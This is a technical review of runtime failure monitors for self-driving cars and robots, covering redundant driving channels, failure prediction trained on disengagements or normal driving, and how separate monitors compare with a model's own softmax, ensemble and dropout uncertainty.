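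Fu and colleagues wanted the extra channels to help against wrong judgements as well as broken parts. They studied more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to the California authorities for 2021. Shortcomings in functions such as perception and planning caused five times as many as technical faults did.

Choosing by majority vote can be dangerous. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a child is crossing the road. Two of three channels detect the child, but only one plans to stop. A vote on what to do would send the car into the child's path, even though a vote on whether a child is there would give the right answer.

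Their design, Daruma, instead checks every channel's plan against every channel's world model, meaning its list of objects and their predicted paths. With three channels, this makes nine checks. Suppose channel A misses the child, channel B expects the child to clear the lane in time, and channel C expects a collision unless the car stops:

| Plan | In A's world model | In B's world model | In C's world model |
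|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive on | Safe | Safe | Collision |
| B: drive on | Safe | Safe | Collision |
| C: stop | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Stopping is safe whichever channel is right, so the car doesn't need to know which one is. But the table would look the same if C had falsely detected a child, and the car would then stop unnecessarily. Whether it stops at all depends on how the system combines the nine results. Daruma uses them, along with reports of technical faults, to calculate a safety score for each channel, but leaves open whether to do this with a decision tree or a weighted sum. A sum that gives much weight to A and B could still lead the car to drive on.

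Checking plans in this way also avoids needless alarms. If one channel steers left of an obstacle and another steers right, their steering angles differ sharply, and a monitor like the one in *Arguing Machines* would raise an alarm. Both plans would pass Daruma's safety checks in both world models, so the car would continue.

Even a real conflict does not always require an immediate switch. Fu and colleagues suggest calculating the last moment at which an intervention would still be safe, a method they take from an earlier version of the Safety Shell. In the dusk example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking within about 1.6 seconds to stop five metres short of the pedestrian. If the channel in control detects the pedestrian within that time, the car does not need to switch. The calculation needs a margin, though, because the distances it uses may be wrong.

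Fu and colleagues compared three open-source driving systems in a simulator: Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot. They ran each in turn through the same eleven clear-weather scenarios while a script drove the car. Apollo missed two objects, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17. Apollo was the most capable overall, but it detected one fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route. Autoware.Auto tracked the same cyclist from the edge of the junction.

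This supports the idea that a weaker channel can sometimes correct a stronger one. It does not test Daruma, because no channel controlled the car and no program chose between them. The comparison is also uneven, since the version of Autoware.Auto was built for parking and openpilot for motorways. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor channel can make the whole system worse, and one that misses 17 objects may do so. Hanselaar and colleagues tested their own method of choosing between channels in numerical simulations, and report that it was at least as safe as the alternatives and let the vehicle continue its journey more often.

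### End-to-end models beside conventional software

End-to-end driving models now most need an independent check, because engineers can't inspect their intermediate steps as easily as a list of objects. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, runs NVIDIA software that combines such a model with conventional software. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the conventional part runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA describes it as a safety-certified perception and planning stack, so it does its own perception rather than simply reusing the model's.

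A third component chooses between them. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists it as a "policy and safety evaluator". Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang CES 2026 keynote*, a second-hand summary of a talk by NVIDIA's chief executive, adds that the end-to-end model drives when confidence is high and the conventional software takes over when it is low. If this confidence is the model's own estimate, the model stays in control when it is confidently wrong. None of these accounts reports how often the evaluator switches or how often it chooses wrongly. The CLA's top Euro NCAP safety rating for 2025 doesn't measure this either, because it covers the whole car, including crash protection.

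Published tests cover a narrower case, in which a learned and a conventional planner receive the same information about the surroundings. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based planner alongside a learned one with some hand-written processing of its output, on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. At every step, a shared verifier rejected any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds if all other road users kept their current speed and direction. A scoring formula then chose between the remaining plans by safety, progress and comfort. If the verifier rejected both, the car braked at 8 m/s².

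| Configuration | Collisions caused by the car | Scenarios with a score of zero | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner with its original safety check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| Learned planner with its original safety check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| Rule-based planner with shared verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| Learned planner with shared verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
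| Both planners with shared verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The shared verifier, not the second planner, reduced collisions from 25 to about 16. It works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard as the original checks, which were active only below 5 m/s. The second planner improved the driving. Fewer scenarios scored zero, and when the verifier rejected one plan, the other was usually acceptable, so the car could continue instead of braking.

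The verifier rejected the rule-based plan in 0.45% of time steps and the learned one in 0.37%. If these rejections were independent, it would have rejected both plans in about three of the 166,806 steps, but it did so in 197. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a car cutting across the road can leave no safe plan. The two planners also shared their input, and the verifier judged both plans with the same simple forecast. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to that forecast and to errors in the perception data. They consider most of the others artefacts of the benchmark, in which some scenarios begin just before an unavoidable crash.

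*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a run-time check based on an end-to-end model's own predictions inherits their limitations. An experiment in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) gives an idea of how much a second planner could still gain. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with sixteen textbook planners that used UniAD's perception unchanged. Nine of them scored higher than the original in HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic camera images.

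UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, so those crashes were avoidable with the same perception. A monitor that ran both planners and always chose correctly between them would therefore have turned at most 17% of the 182 runs into completed routes. Some of the textbook planner's failures in the other 151 runs may be due to its own planning, but where UniAD's perception had missed the other car, only a channel with separate perception could have supplied the missing information.

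## Predicting failure of the whole pipeline

A second driving channel with its own sensors is expensive, and the system still needs a way to choose between the two channels when they disagree. A cheaper kind of monitor treats the whole pipeline as one unit. It learns from past drives to estimate whether the vehicle is about to fail at its task, for example by hitting something, leaving the road, getting stuck or needing a human to take over.

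Monitoring the whole pipeline changes which errors count as failures. Suppose a detector labels a parked van as a truck and places it half a metre too far to the right. A monitor of object detection should raise an alarm, but a monitor of the whole pipeline should not if the car passes the van with plenty of room. Conversely, errors in perception, prediction and planning that are each too small to count as a failure can together bring the car dangerously close to a cyclist.

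However, the alarm doesn't show which module is faulty, so the car can only respond with something that helps in most cases, such as slowing down, and engineers need other tools to find the fault. Training data is also scarcer, because a well-developed vehicle may drive for days without failing at its task. Researchers have therefore trained many of these monitors on substitutes for real failures, and the choice of substitute largely determines what the monitor predicts.

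### Candidate flight paths as labels

Daftry and colleagues chose labels that measure something between a module's error and a failed task. Their drone sent images from a single front camera to a computer on the ground, which estimated depth by comparing successive images. The planner scored 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long, and the drone followed the best one. To collect training data, they mounted a stereo camera beside the front camera and ran two pipelines in parallel, one on each source of depth. They treated the stereo result as correct and labelled each image with the share of candidate paths that the single-camera pipeline correctly judged to be free or blocked.

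Suppose a tree stands 12 metres ahead and the depth estimate is 9 metres. The error is large, but no candidate path reaches 9 metres, so all 78 judgements are right. Now suppose the tree is 4.5 metres ahead and the estimate is 5.5. The error is only 1 metre, but six paths that end in the trunk are wrongly judged free, and the label drops to 72/78, or 92%. The label doesn't record whether the drone would crash, because the drone follows only one path and the label is 92% whether or not that path is among the six.

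The monitor has two networks with the same design as AlexNet, an early image classifier. One takes the current image, and the other takes the optical flow, which is the apparent motion of each pixel over several frames. Another layer combines their outputs, and a linear classifier (a support vector machine) converts the result into a failure score between 0 and 1. Daftry and colleagues collected 60,000 images at several locations in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept each continuous stretch of video in one set, because a random split would have put nearly identical frames into both.

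In flight, a score above 0.5 interrupted normal planning. The drone then moved parallel to the image plane, without turning, for three seconds until the images became more reliable. Daftry and colleagues designed these manoeuvres by hand for two known weaknesses of their depth estimation, bad exposure and pure rotation. A single camera needs to change position to measure depth, and turning on the spot doesn't change its position.

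They flew the drone through dense forest at 1.5 m/s, on a light tether that regulations required, and measured how far it got before the pilot had to prevent a crash. With the monitor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average, significantly farther than without it. The difference was greater in the denser forest (about one tree per 36 square metres) than in the sparser one (one per 144).

The result combines the effects of the alarm and the emergency manoeuvres, because the drone without the monitor never performed the manoeuvres. They may improve depth estimates whenever the drone performs them, so isolating the value of the alarm would require a test with the same manoeuvres at random moments. Some alarms may also have been unnecessary. The monitor reacted to overexposed images and fast rotation, as intended, but also to open ground, where a drone has little to hit. The test flights did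 not record true depths, which could have shown whether these alarms were justified.

Daftry and colleagues also compared the monitor with the depth estimator's built-in uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its estimates over all pixels. They ranked the test images by each method, discarded those rated least reliable, and measured the depth error on the rest. The error was smaller when they used the monitor's ranking, although the monitor used no information about how the estimator worked. The monitor also outperformed variance with two other depth estimators. With the least accurate of these, variance was little better than chance.

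This comparison measured depth error rather than crashes, so it doesn't show which method would prevent more of them. An average over all pixels is also a weak measure of built-in uncertainty, because high variance on one thin branch barely changes the average. Daftry and colleagues recommend combining the two methods where a system has the resources to run both. The monitor alone is faster, because it can reject an image before the depth estimator has processed it.

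### Departures from a human driver

For a car, the most plentiful record of good driving is what human drivers did. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to compute steering and speed from front-camera video, and counted a large departure from the human driver as a failure. If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering-wheel angle and speed at time $t$, and $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{S}_t$ are the network's, then

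$$g_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |A_t - \bar{A}_t| \ge T_a \ \text{ or } \ |S_t - \bar{S}_t| \ge T_s,$$

and $g_t = 0$ otherwise. $T_a$ and $T_s$ are the thresholds for steering and speed. To give the driver time to react, the monitor predicts whether a failure will occur at any of the next eight time steps, which cover two seconds:

$$G_t = \max(g_t, g_{t+1}, \dots, g_{t+8}).$$

A predicted 1 marks the scene as hazardous, and the car should ask the driver for help.

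Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 video sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first and the monitor on the second, and tested both on the third. As with Kuhn's segmentation monitor, training the monitor on separate data keeps its labels from understating the network's errors. The monitor has the same architecture as the driving network, except for its last layers. They report that a monitor can learn to predict the driving network's failures.

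The labels are easy to get, because any recorded drive supplies them, but they measure how much the network's choice differs from the human's, not how dangerous it is. If the human overtakes a cyclist and the network would have waited behind, the scene counts as hazardous although both choices are safe. The network also never drove the car, and at every step it received the human's speed and steering from the preceding second. The labels therefore include no cases where a small steering error by the network moves the car, so that the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position and the errors can build up.

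### Disengagements on BMW test drives

For the part of his thesis on whole systems, Kuhn used recordings that BMW provided from months of automated test drives on city roads and highways near Munich, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. He extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,624 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second sequences from uninterrupted driving.

Kuhn trained three monitors, each using three seconds of data at a time. The first takes the vehicle state (speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn). The second takes the car's planned trajectories, which extend three seconds ahead and are updated by the planner ten times per second. The third takes front-camera images, from which he computed differences between frames one second apart, much as Fridman and colleagues had done. A combined monitor averages the three failure probabilities.

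| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.85 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.87 | 5.9 ms |
| Images | 85.1% | 0.92 | 59.5 ms |
| Images and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.96 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.96 | 69.2 ms |

The test set contained about 260 sequences of each kind, so differences of less than one percentage point mean little. The gain from combining images with trajectories is larger.

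Planned trajectories can reveal trouble before the car's motion does. In one sequence, the car repeatedly planned to move into the left lane but stayed in its own. Each new plan needed a sharper turn, until the last one brought the car to a halt and the safety driver took over. The trajectory monitor was more accurate than the state monitor when the disengagement was more than three seconds away, and slightly less accurate within the last three seconds.

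Each monitor needs three seconds of data, so its first prediction in a ten-second sequence comes seven seconds before the disengagement. At that point, the combined monitor detected over 86% of the failures, with a false alarm rate below 15%. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) built an earlier version that used only vehicle state and images. It was more than 85% accurate at the same lead time, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

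These figures come from data in which half the sequences end in failure. In ordinary traffic, disengagements are far rarer than uninterrupted driving, so most alarms at this rate would be false.

Kuhn selected the successful sequences at random, which may also have made the task easier. Many of them probably show a car moving steadily along an easy stretch of road, whereas disengagements tend to occur in difficult places. On average, the cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the successful sequences. The state monitor appears to have relied on this difference, because the car drove about half as fast in the successful sequences it misclassified as failures as in those it classified correctly. The 2020 paper describes the image monitor as detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". Detecting these is useful for a warning, but a car passes through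 most crowded intersections without trouble. A stricter test would compare each disengagement with successful drives through the same intersection.

### What a disengagement records

A disengagement is closer to a real failure than a departure from human steering is, but some of the disengagements in Kuhn's data were automatic. The car's safety system hands control to the driver when it detects a violated requirement. In such systems, this can be a minimum distance, a minimum confidence in detected objects or a minimum quality of sensor data. A monitor trained on these cases partly learns to predict the safety system's alarms. It can warn the driver earlier, but it doesn't reveal failures that the safety system misses.

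In the remaining cases, the safety driver took over because the situation seemed too dangerous or too complex. These cases are more valuable because the car would have continued. But a cautious driver may take over after late braking that another driver would accept, and Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement prevented a crash. If the car made a dangerous mistake that neither the driver nor the safety system noticed, the sequence could have entered the data as a success. The published accuracies combine automatic and manual disengagements, so they don't show how well the monitor predicts the manual ones.

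Some disengagements also cannot be predicted several seconds ahead. A pedestrian who steps into the road may not have been visible seven seconds earlier, so the monitor can at best estimate that such events are likely at that spot. The monitor also averages its output over up to three seconds to suppress brief false alarms, which delays its reaction to sudden changes.

For comparison, Kuhn tested two methods that need no failure labels. In the first, as in *Arguing Machines*, he trained a network to imitate the BMW's steering and used its disagreement with the car as the warning. This gave an AUROC of 0.58. The second used the variance among five such networks and gave 0.64. The image monitor scored 0.92 in the same test. Steering disagreement provides little information when a car is waiting behind a badly parked lorry with its wheels straight. The variance result is also a limited test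 of built-in uncertainty, because it came from the imitation networks, not BMW's own software.

### Learning from normal driving alone

Few developers have months of recorded disengagements. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, present SelfOracle, a monitor that needs only images of normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the kinds of scene in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. The error is the average squared difference between the original pixels $x$ and the reconstructed ones $x'$:

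$$e = \frac{1}{WHC} \sum (x - x')^2,$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height in pixels and $C$ is the number of colour channels.

To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from normal driving. Engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1 in 1,000 images, and the threshold is the error that normal images exceed at that rate according to the fitted curve. At ten images per second, this would still mean one false alarm every 100 seconds on average if a single image could trigger an alarm. SelfOracle therefore benefits from also tracking the error over successive images, where a steady rise can be a sign of trouble.

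Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on networks that steer a simulated car. They added rain, snow and changes between day and night, all absent from the networks' training data, and recorded when the car crashed or left the road. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead. Its false alarm rate was 1% in the conditions it was trained on. That figure doesn't include needless alarms in new conditions that the car can handle, such as light rain.

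*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it has no information about how the driving network works. The two are connected only through their shared training images. The autoencoder can still reconstruct a familiar bend well, and so raise no alarm, when the network steers badly on it. A new mural beside the road may increase the reconstruction error even though the steering is fine. SelfOracle therefore predicts failures to the extent that unfamiliar images cause them, and the simulations concentrated on failures of this kind.

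### From common errors to rare failures

Another way to cope with scarce failures is to learn in two steps. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) first train a monitor on perception errors, which are common, and then use the few recorded task failures to learn which of those errors matter. They argue that a network trained directly on camera images would need many examples of failure, and that with only a few it may associate a collision with the colour of the carpet where it happened.

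The robot finds obstacles with a stereo camera. A depth camera supplies labels to train a monitor of depth errors, much as in IVOA. This monitor selects every image patch that is more likely than not to have a wrong depth. Two more networks then receive only the selected patches. The first takes all of them together, at their original positions on a blank background, and estimates the probability of a task failure. The second checks each patch separately for a possible cause. The robot accepts a predicted failure only if the second network also finds a cause.

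Labels for the second step come from human interventions. Patches that appear within a fixed time before an intervention count as associated with the failure that prompted it. Rabiee and colleagues distinguish catastrophic failures, such as collisions, from failures where the robot gets stuck but can continue with help.

This design recovers some of the information that whole-pipeline monitors usually lose, because each alarm identifies a suspect patch of the image. However, it predicts only failures that begin with a depth error. If the robot gets lost in a corridor where every depth estimate is correct, the monitor finds no suspect patch and predicts a zero probability of failure.

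The robot uses the predictions to choose its route as well as to stop. Its map consists of places and the connections between them, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. Suppose a short corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10% risk that the robot gets stuck for 300 seconds. The expected travel time is 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 seconds. A detour that takes 80 seconds and has a 1% risk of the same delay has an expected time of 83 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

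Each new observation updates the probability of failure. If $p$ is the probability predicted from the current images, the robot computes

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + \ell_{t-1} - \ell_0,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the odds of failure after observation $t$, and $\ell_0$ is its value before the first one. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1% and twice predicts 70% for the same corridor. After the first prediction the probability is 70%, and after the second it is 99.8%, because the formula treats the two as independent evidence. If the same harmless reflection caused both, the robot will avoid a corridor it could have used. It will then rarely collect the observations that would correct the mistake.

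Rabiee and colleagues compared their method with a planner that records where the robot has failed before, testing both in environments that were new to them.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, record of past failures | Completed, perception monitor | Catastrophic failures avoided, record of past failures | Catastrophic failures avoided, perception monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 73% | 100% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
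| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 80% | 100% | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 83% | 97% | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

A planner that relies on past failures can avoid a place only after failing there, so it performs worst in new environments. Its disadvantage should shrink the longer the robot stays in the same building. The real-robot tests are also small.

To test the two-step idea more directly, Rabiee and colleagues trained a single network on the same simulated data to predict task failures from whole camera images. It performed about as well as the two-step method in the environment where they had collected the data, but clearly worse in a new one. This supports their argument that perception errors carry over between places better than raw images do. The two-step method still depends on similar examples, since most of its wrong predictions involved causes of failure that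 looked very different from those in the training data.

### Robot policies trained end to end

Scarce failures are less of a problem for robots that manipulate objects, because these robots still fail often and dropping a cup does little harm. Many of these robots now use an end-to-end policy, a single model that converts camera images into movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". One policy can attempt many tasks, so a failure detector that needed retraining for each task would be of limited use.

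*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector designed to work across tasks. It uses the policy's internal values to estimate the likelihood that the current attempt will fail. The detector is trained on both successful and failed attempts, then tested on tasks it has not been trained on. This can work because the internal values differ between success and failure in similar ways from task to task. In tests with three policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST), both in simulation and on real robots, SAFE outperformed the other detectors and offered the best compromise between accuracy and early detection. Xiong and colleagues' RiskMonitor applies a similar idea to cars, using the internal values of driving planners, but it predicts near-collisions over a fixed three seconds.

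SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the calibration method that planning monitors use to size their sets of possible positions. Suppose engineers record 99 successful attempts and note the highest failure score in each. If they set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores, a new successful attempt under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. The method doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector finds, which depends on how well the scores separate failures from successes.

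*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. FAIL-Detect learns without failed attempts because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. Like SelfOracle, it treats departures from what it learned as signs of trouble. It computes a score for the current attempt and compares that score with a band set by conformal prediction.

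The paper tests several ways of computing the score, and their best balanced accuracy in simulation averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm, so 76% could mean that the detector finds 76% of failures and raises an alarm in 24% of successful attempts. Those error rates could be acceptable if an alarm only made the robot pause and try again, but not if every alarm called a human.

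On average, the alarm sounded in less time than a successful attempt takes to finish. This is a lenient standard for speed, since an alarm can meet it and still sound after the robot has dropped a cup halfway through the task.

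## What separate monitors catch that a model's own uncertainty misses

A separate monitor needs training data, computing time and sometimes another sensor, so it is worth adding only if it catches failures that the model's built-in uncertainty misses. In theory it should, because each common form of built-in uncertainty ignores some kind of error by design. In direct tests, however, built-in uncertainty has often matched or beaten separate monitors.

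### Scores that stay high far from the data

A classifier computes a raw value $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax converts these values into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax scores cover only the model's own classes and always add up to 1, so there is no score for "something else". A model with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian might compute raw values of 1, 0 and 4 for a deer, which gives "pedestrian" a score of 94%. If all three raw values were 6 lower, which would suggest that the deer matches every class poorly, the score would still be 94%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the values.

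Distance from the training data can make this worse. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that a very common type of network almost always gives high confidence on such inputs. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and this makes the whole network a patchwork of linear pieces. If you multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$, you eventually stay within one piece, where the raw values are

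$$z(tx) = t\,Vx + a$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. The gap between two classes therefore grows in proportion to $t$. With two classes and a gap of $0.5t$, the higher score is 62% at $t = 1$, 99.3% at $t = 10$ and 99.995% at $t = 20$, although the last input resembles nothing the network was trained on.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a network can't reach arbitrarily high confidence on camera images, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. The theorem explains why nothing in the network's design lowers its confidence on strange inputs, but it can't be used to estimate how often a car will meet them.

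Some remedies need no separate monitor. Hein and colleagues add a training step that enforces low confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that outscores the others there. Neither addresses wrong answers on images that resemble the training data.

### Errors that an ensemble shares

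An ensemble measures disagreement, which reveals an error only if the members make different errors. For an ensemble of $N$ networks that estimate depth, Rabiee and Biswas compute the variance as

$$\sigma_{\text{ens}}^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i^2 - \mu_{\text{ens}}^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the estimate of network $i$, $\mu_{\text{ens}}$ is the average estimate and $\sigma^2$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. They then assume that the average is correct apart from random scatter. The probability of an error above 1 metre is therefore

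$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{ens}}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve.

Now suppose three networks estimate the distance to a plain white van 5 metres away as 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 metres. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.1%, yet the estimate is off by 3 metres. The networks started from different random weights but learned from the same images. If those images contained few plain white surfaces, all three may make the same error. Dropout sampling has this problem too, and its "members" even share most of their weights.

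A monitor trained on failure labels can learn an error of this kind, because its labels come from an outside reference such as a lidar. It can then raise an alarm even though all the networks agree. (Engineers could also use those labels to retrain the networks themselves.)

### Formulas that assume the right match

Classical algorithms often come with an uncertainty formula derived from geometry. For a stereo camera with focal length $f$ and a gap $b$ between its two lenses, a small error $\sigma_d$ in the measured shift produces an error in the distance $Z$ of

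$$\sigma_Z = \frac{Z^2}{f b}\, \sigma_d.$$

For a stereo camera with focal length $f = 700$ pixels, baseline $b = 0.12$ metres and half a pixel of matching noise, a measured distance of 8 metres has an uncertainty of 0.38 metres. But if the algorithm matched the wrong points on a van that is actually 5 metres away, the error is 3 metres, about eight times the stated uncertainty. That uncertainty reflects only how precisely the algorithm located the match and assumes the match is correct.

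Rabiee and Biswas make the same objection to the Cramér-Rao bound, which engineers use in mapping, calibration and tracking. The bound gives the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. It tends to understate the uncertainty because it is a minimum and because, in practice, it assumes correct matches and an accurate model of the sensor noise.

### Certainty about a false input

A planner's confidence has a different limit, since it applies only if the planner's input is right. Suppose a planner correctly estimates that its path is safe with a probability of 99.9%, given the object list. If the list is right 98% of the time, and half the paths planned from a wrong list happen to be safe anyway, the path is actually safe with a probability of

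$$0.98 \times 0.999 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.989.$$

The risk is 1.1%, eleven times the planner's estimate. Passing perception's uncertainty to the planner would help when perception detects a pedestrian with low confidence, but not when it misses one and reports no uncertainty.

### The information argument

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a paper on evaluating AI models, proves a simple result that also applies here. Let $P(s)$ be the internal values that a model computes from an input $s$. Any confidence score computed from those values has the form $g(P(s))$. If two inputs have the same internal values, then

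$$P(s) = P(s') \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(P(s)) = g(P(s')).$$

A detector's early layers might reduce an image of a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge to the same values as an image of the hedge alone. The detector then finds no pedestrian in either image and is equally confident about both, so no recalculation of its confidence can flag the first without also flagging the second. A monitor that reads only those internal values has the same limit. A monitor that receives the original image may still find a faint outline of the coat, and if the pixels don't differ either, a lidar or thermal camera could still distinguish the two scenes.

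Mahran also proves that adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can distinguish if and only if the new monitor can tell apart at least one pair of inputs that none of the others can. Engineers can therefore assess a proposed monitor by looking for two situations that it could tell apart but the existing system can't.

The argument is weaker in practice than in theory. Networks rarely compute exactly the same internal values for two different images, so the detector may retain a trace of the pedestrian that is too weak to use. In an ensemble, one member may also distinguish images that another cannot. And a monitor may not learn to use all the information it receives. Kuhn's segmentation monitor performed better with the segmentation model's features than with raw pixels, although the model computed those features from the same pixels.

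### How good plain confidence scores are

An overconfident score can still make a good alarm. If a classifier's confidence is 99.9% whenever it is right and 97% whenever it is wrong, it is badly overconfident when it is wrong, but a threshold of 98% would perfectly separate its errors from its correct predictions. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can't tell from the theory above how useful they are as alarms.

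Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, compared softmax scores, dropout sampling and ensembles on four image-classification tasks: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each alarm threshold for a chosen false alarm rate on ordinary images, then tested on both ordinary and corrupted images. They measured the share of images the alarm let through and the accuracy on those images.

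Even the simplest method, a threshold on the highest softmax score, worked well. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, it raised accuracy on ordinary traffic signs from 81% to 97% while letting through 75% of the images. On corrupted digits, it raised accuracy from 74% to 96% but let through only 48% of the images.

Weiss and Tonella's rankings give only limited support to their conclusion that ensembles perform best overall, though no method is best everywhere. On the three tasks where they tested ensembles, the highest softmax score had an average rank of 5.1 among eleven methods. Only one of the four ways of measuring an ensemble's uncertainty ranked better, the share of members that disagree with the overall answer, which averaged 3.9. The other three averaged between 6.2 and 7.8. On traffic signs, the task closest to driving, the highest softmax score ranked first. Dropout sampling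 has a stronger basis in theory but ranked below the highest softmax score on average.

Larger comparisons also favour the simple score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from mostly separate research fields, including uncertainty estimates, learned confidence scores and detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. A plain softmax score performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that none of the more advanced methods consistently beat it on medical images. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), the highest softmax score is still the baseline for judging new methods.

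These results show that a model's own uncertainty is a strong alternative to a separate monitor and takes almost no extra computation. But they all come from classification, where the model gives every image a label and a confidence score. An object detector gives no score to a pedestrian it misses, which may be why low average confidence did worse than guessing at flagging failures in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

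### A separate monitor against an ensemble

Rabiee and Biswas compared the two approaches on GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. They trained a separate monitor on GA-Net's recorded errors and tested it against an ensemble of three GA-Nets and against dropout sampling with three runs. They counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than 1 metre.

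They trained everything on simulated drives through a city. One test used new drives through the same city, and the other used a residential neighbourhood absent from the training data. They tested the ensemble and dropout sampling with and without calibration, which here means choosing the constant $\sigma$ to fit the errors on the training data.

The published precision, recall and F1 (a score that combines the two) are consistent with each other only if each is an average over failures and successes. For example, uncalibrated dropout sampling predicted almost no failures, yet its recall is 0.5, the average of nearly 0 for failures and nearly 1 for successes. If so, about 2.5% of pixels failed in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood, which makes it possible to calculate the detection and false alarm rates.

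| Method | City: F1 | City: detection rate | City: false alarm rate | Neighbourhood: F1 | Neighbourhood: detection rate | Neighbourhood: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 0.687 | 80% | 5.5% | 0.652 | 74% | 11.3% |
| Ensemble, calibrated | 0.720 | 74% | 3.8% | 0.720 | 72% | 6.3% |
| Dropout sampling, calibrated | 0.626 | 67% | 7.4% | 0.672 | 72% | 9.3% |
| Ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.616 | 15% | 0.1% | 0.488 | near 0% | near 0% |
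| Dropout sampling, uncalibrated | 0.494 | near 0% | near 0% | 0.488 | near 0% | near 0% |

The calibrated ensemble has the highest F1 in both places. In the city, the separate monitor catches more failures than the ensemble but raises more false alarms, so the choice between them depends on how harmful a false alarm is. In the neighbourhood, the ensemble is the better alarm for most purposes, because it catches almost as many failures as the monitor with little more than half the false alarms. Averaging three separate monitors there raised the detection rate to 79%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 13%.

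The ensemble's F1 is the same in both places, even though both of its error rates are higher in the neighbourhood. Failures are more common there, so a larger share of its alarms is correct, which offsets the higher error rates in the F1 score.

Calibration made the biggest difference. The constant $\sigma^2$ is the same for every pixel, so changing it affects how much disagreement triggers an alarm but not which pixels the ensemble rates as most uncertain. The ensemble's disagreement was therefore already informative before calibration, but the failure probabilities computed from it were far too low. Calibration needs measured errors, so the ensemble loses some of its advantage of working without failure labels.

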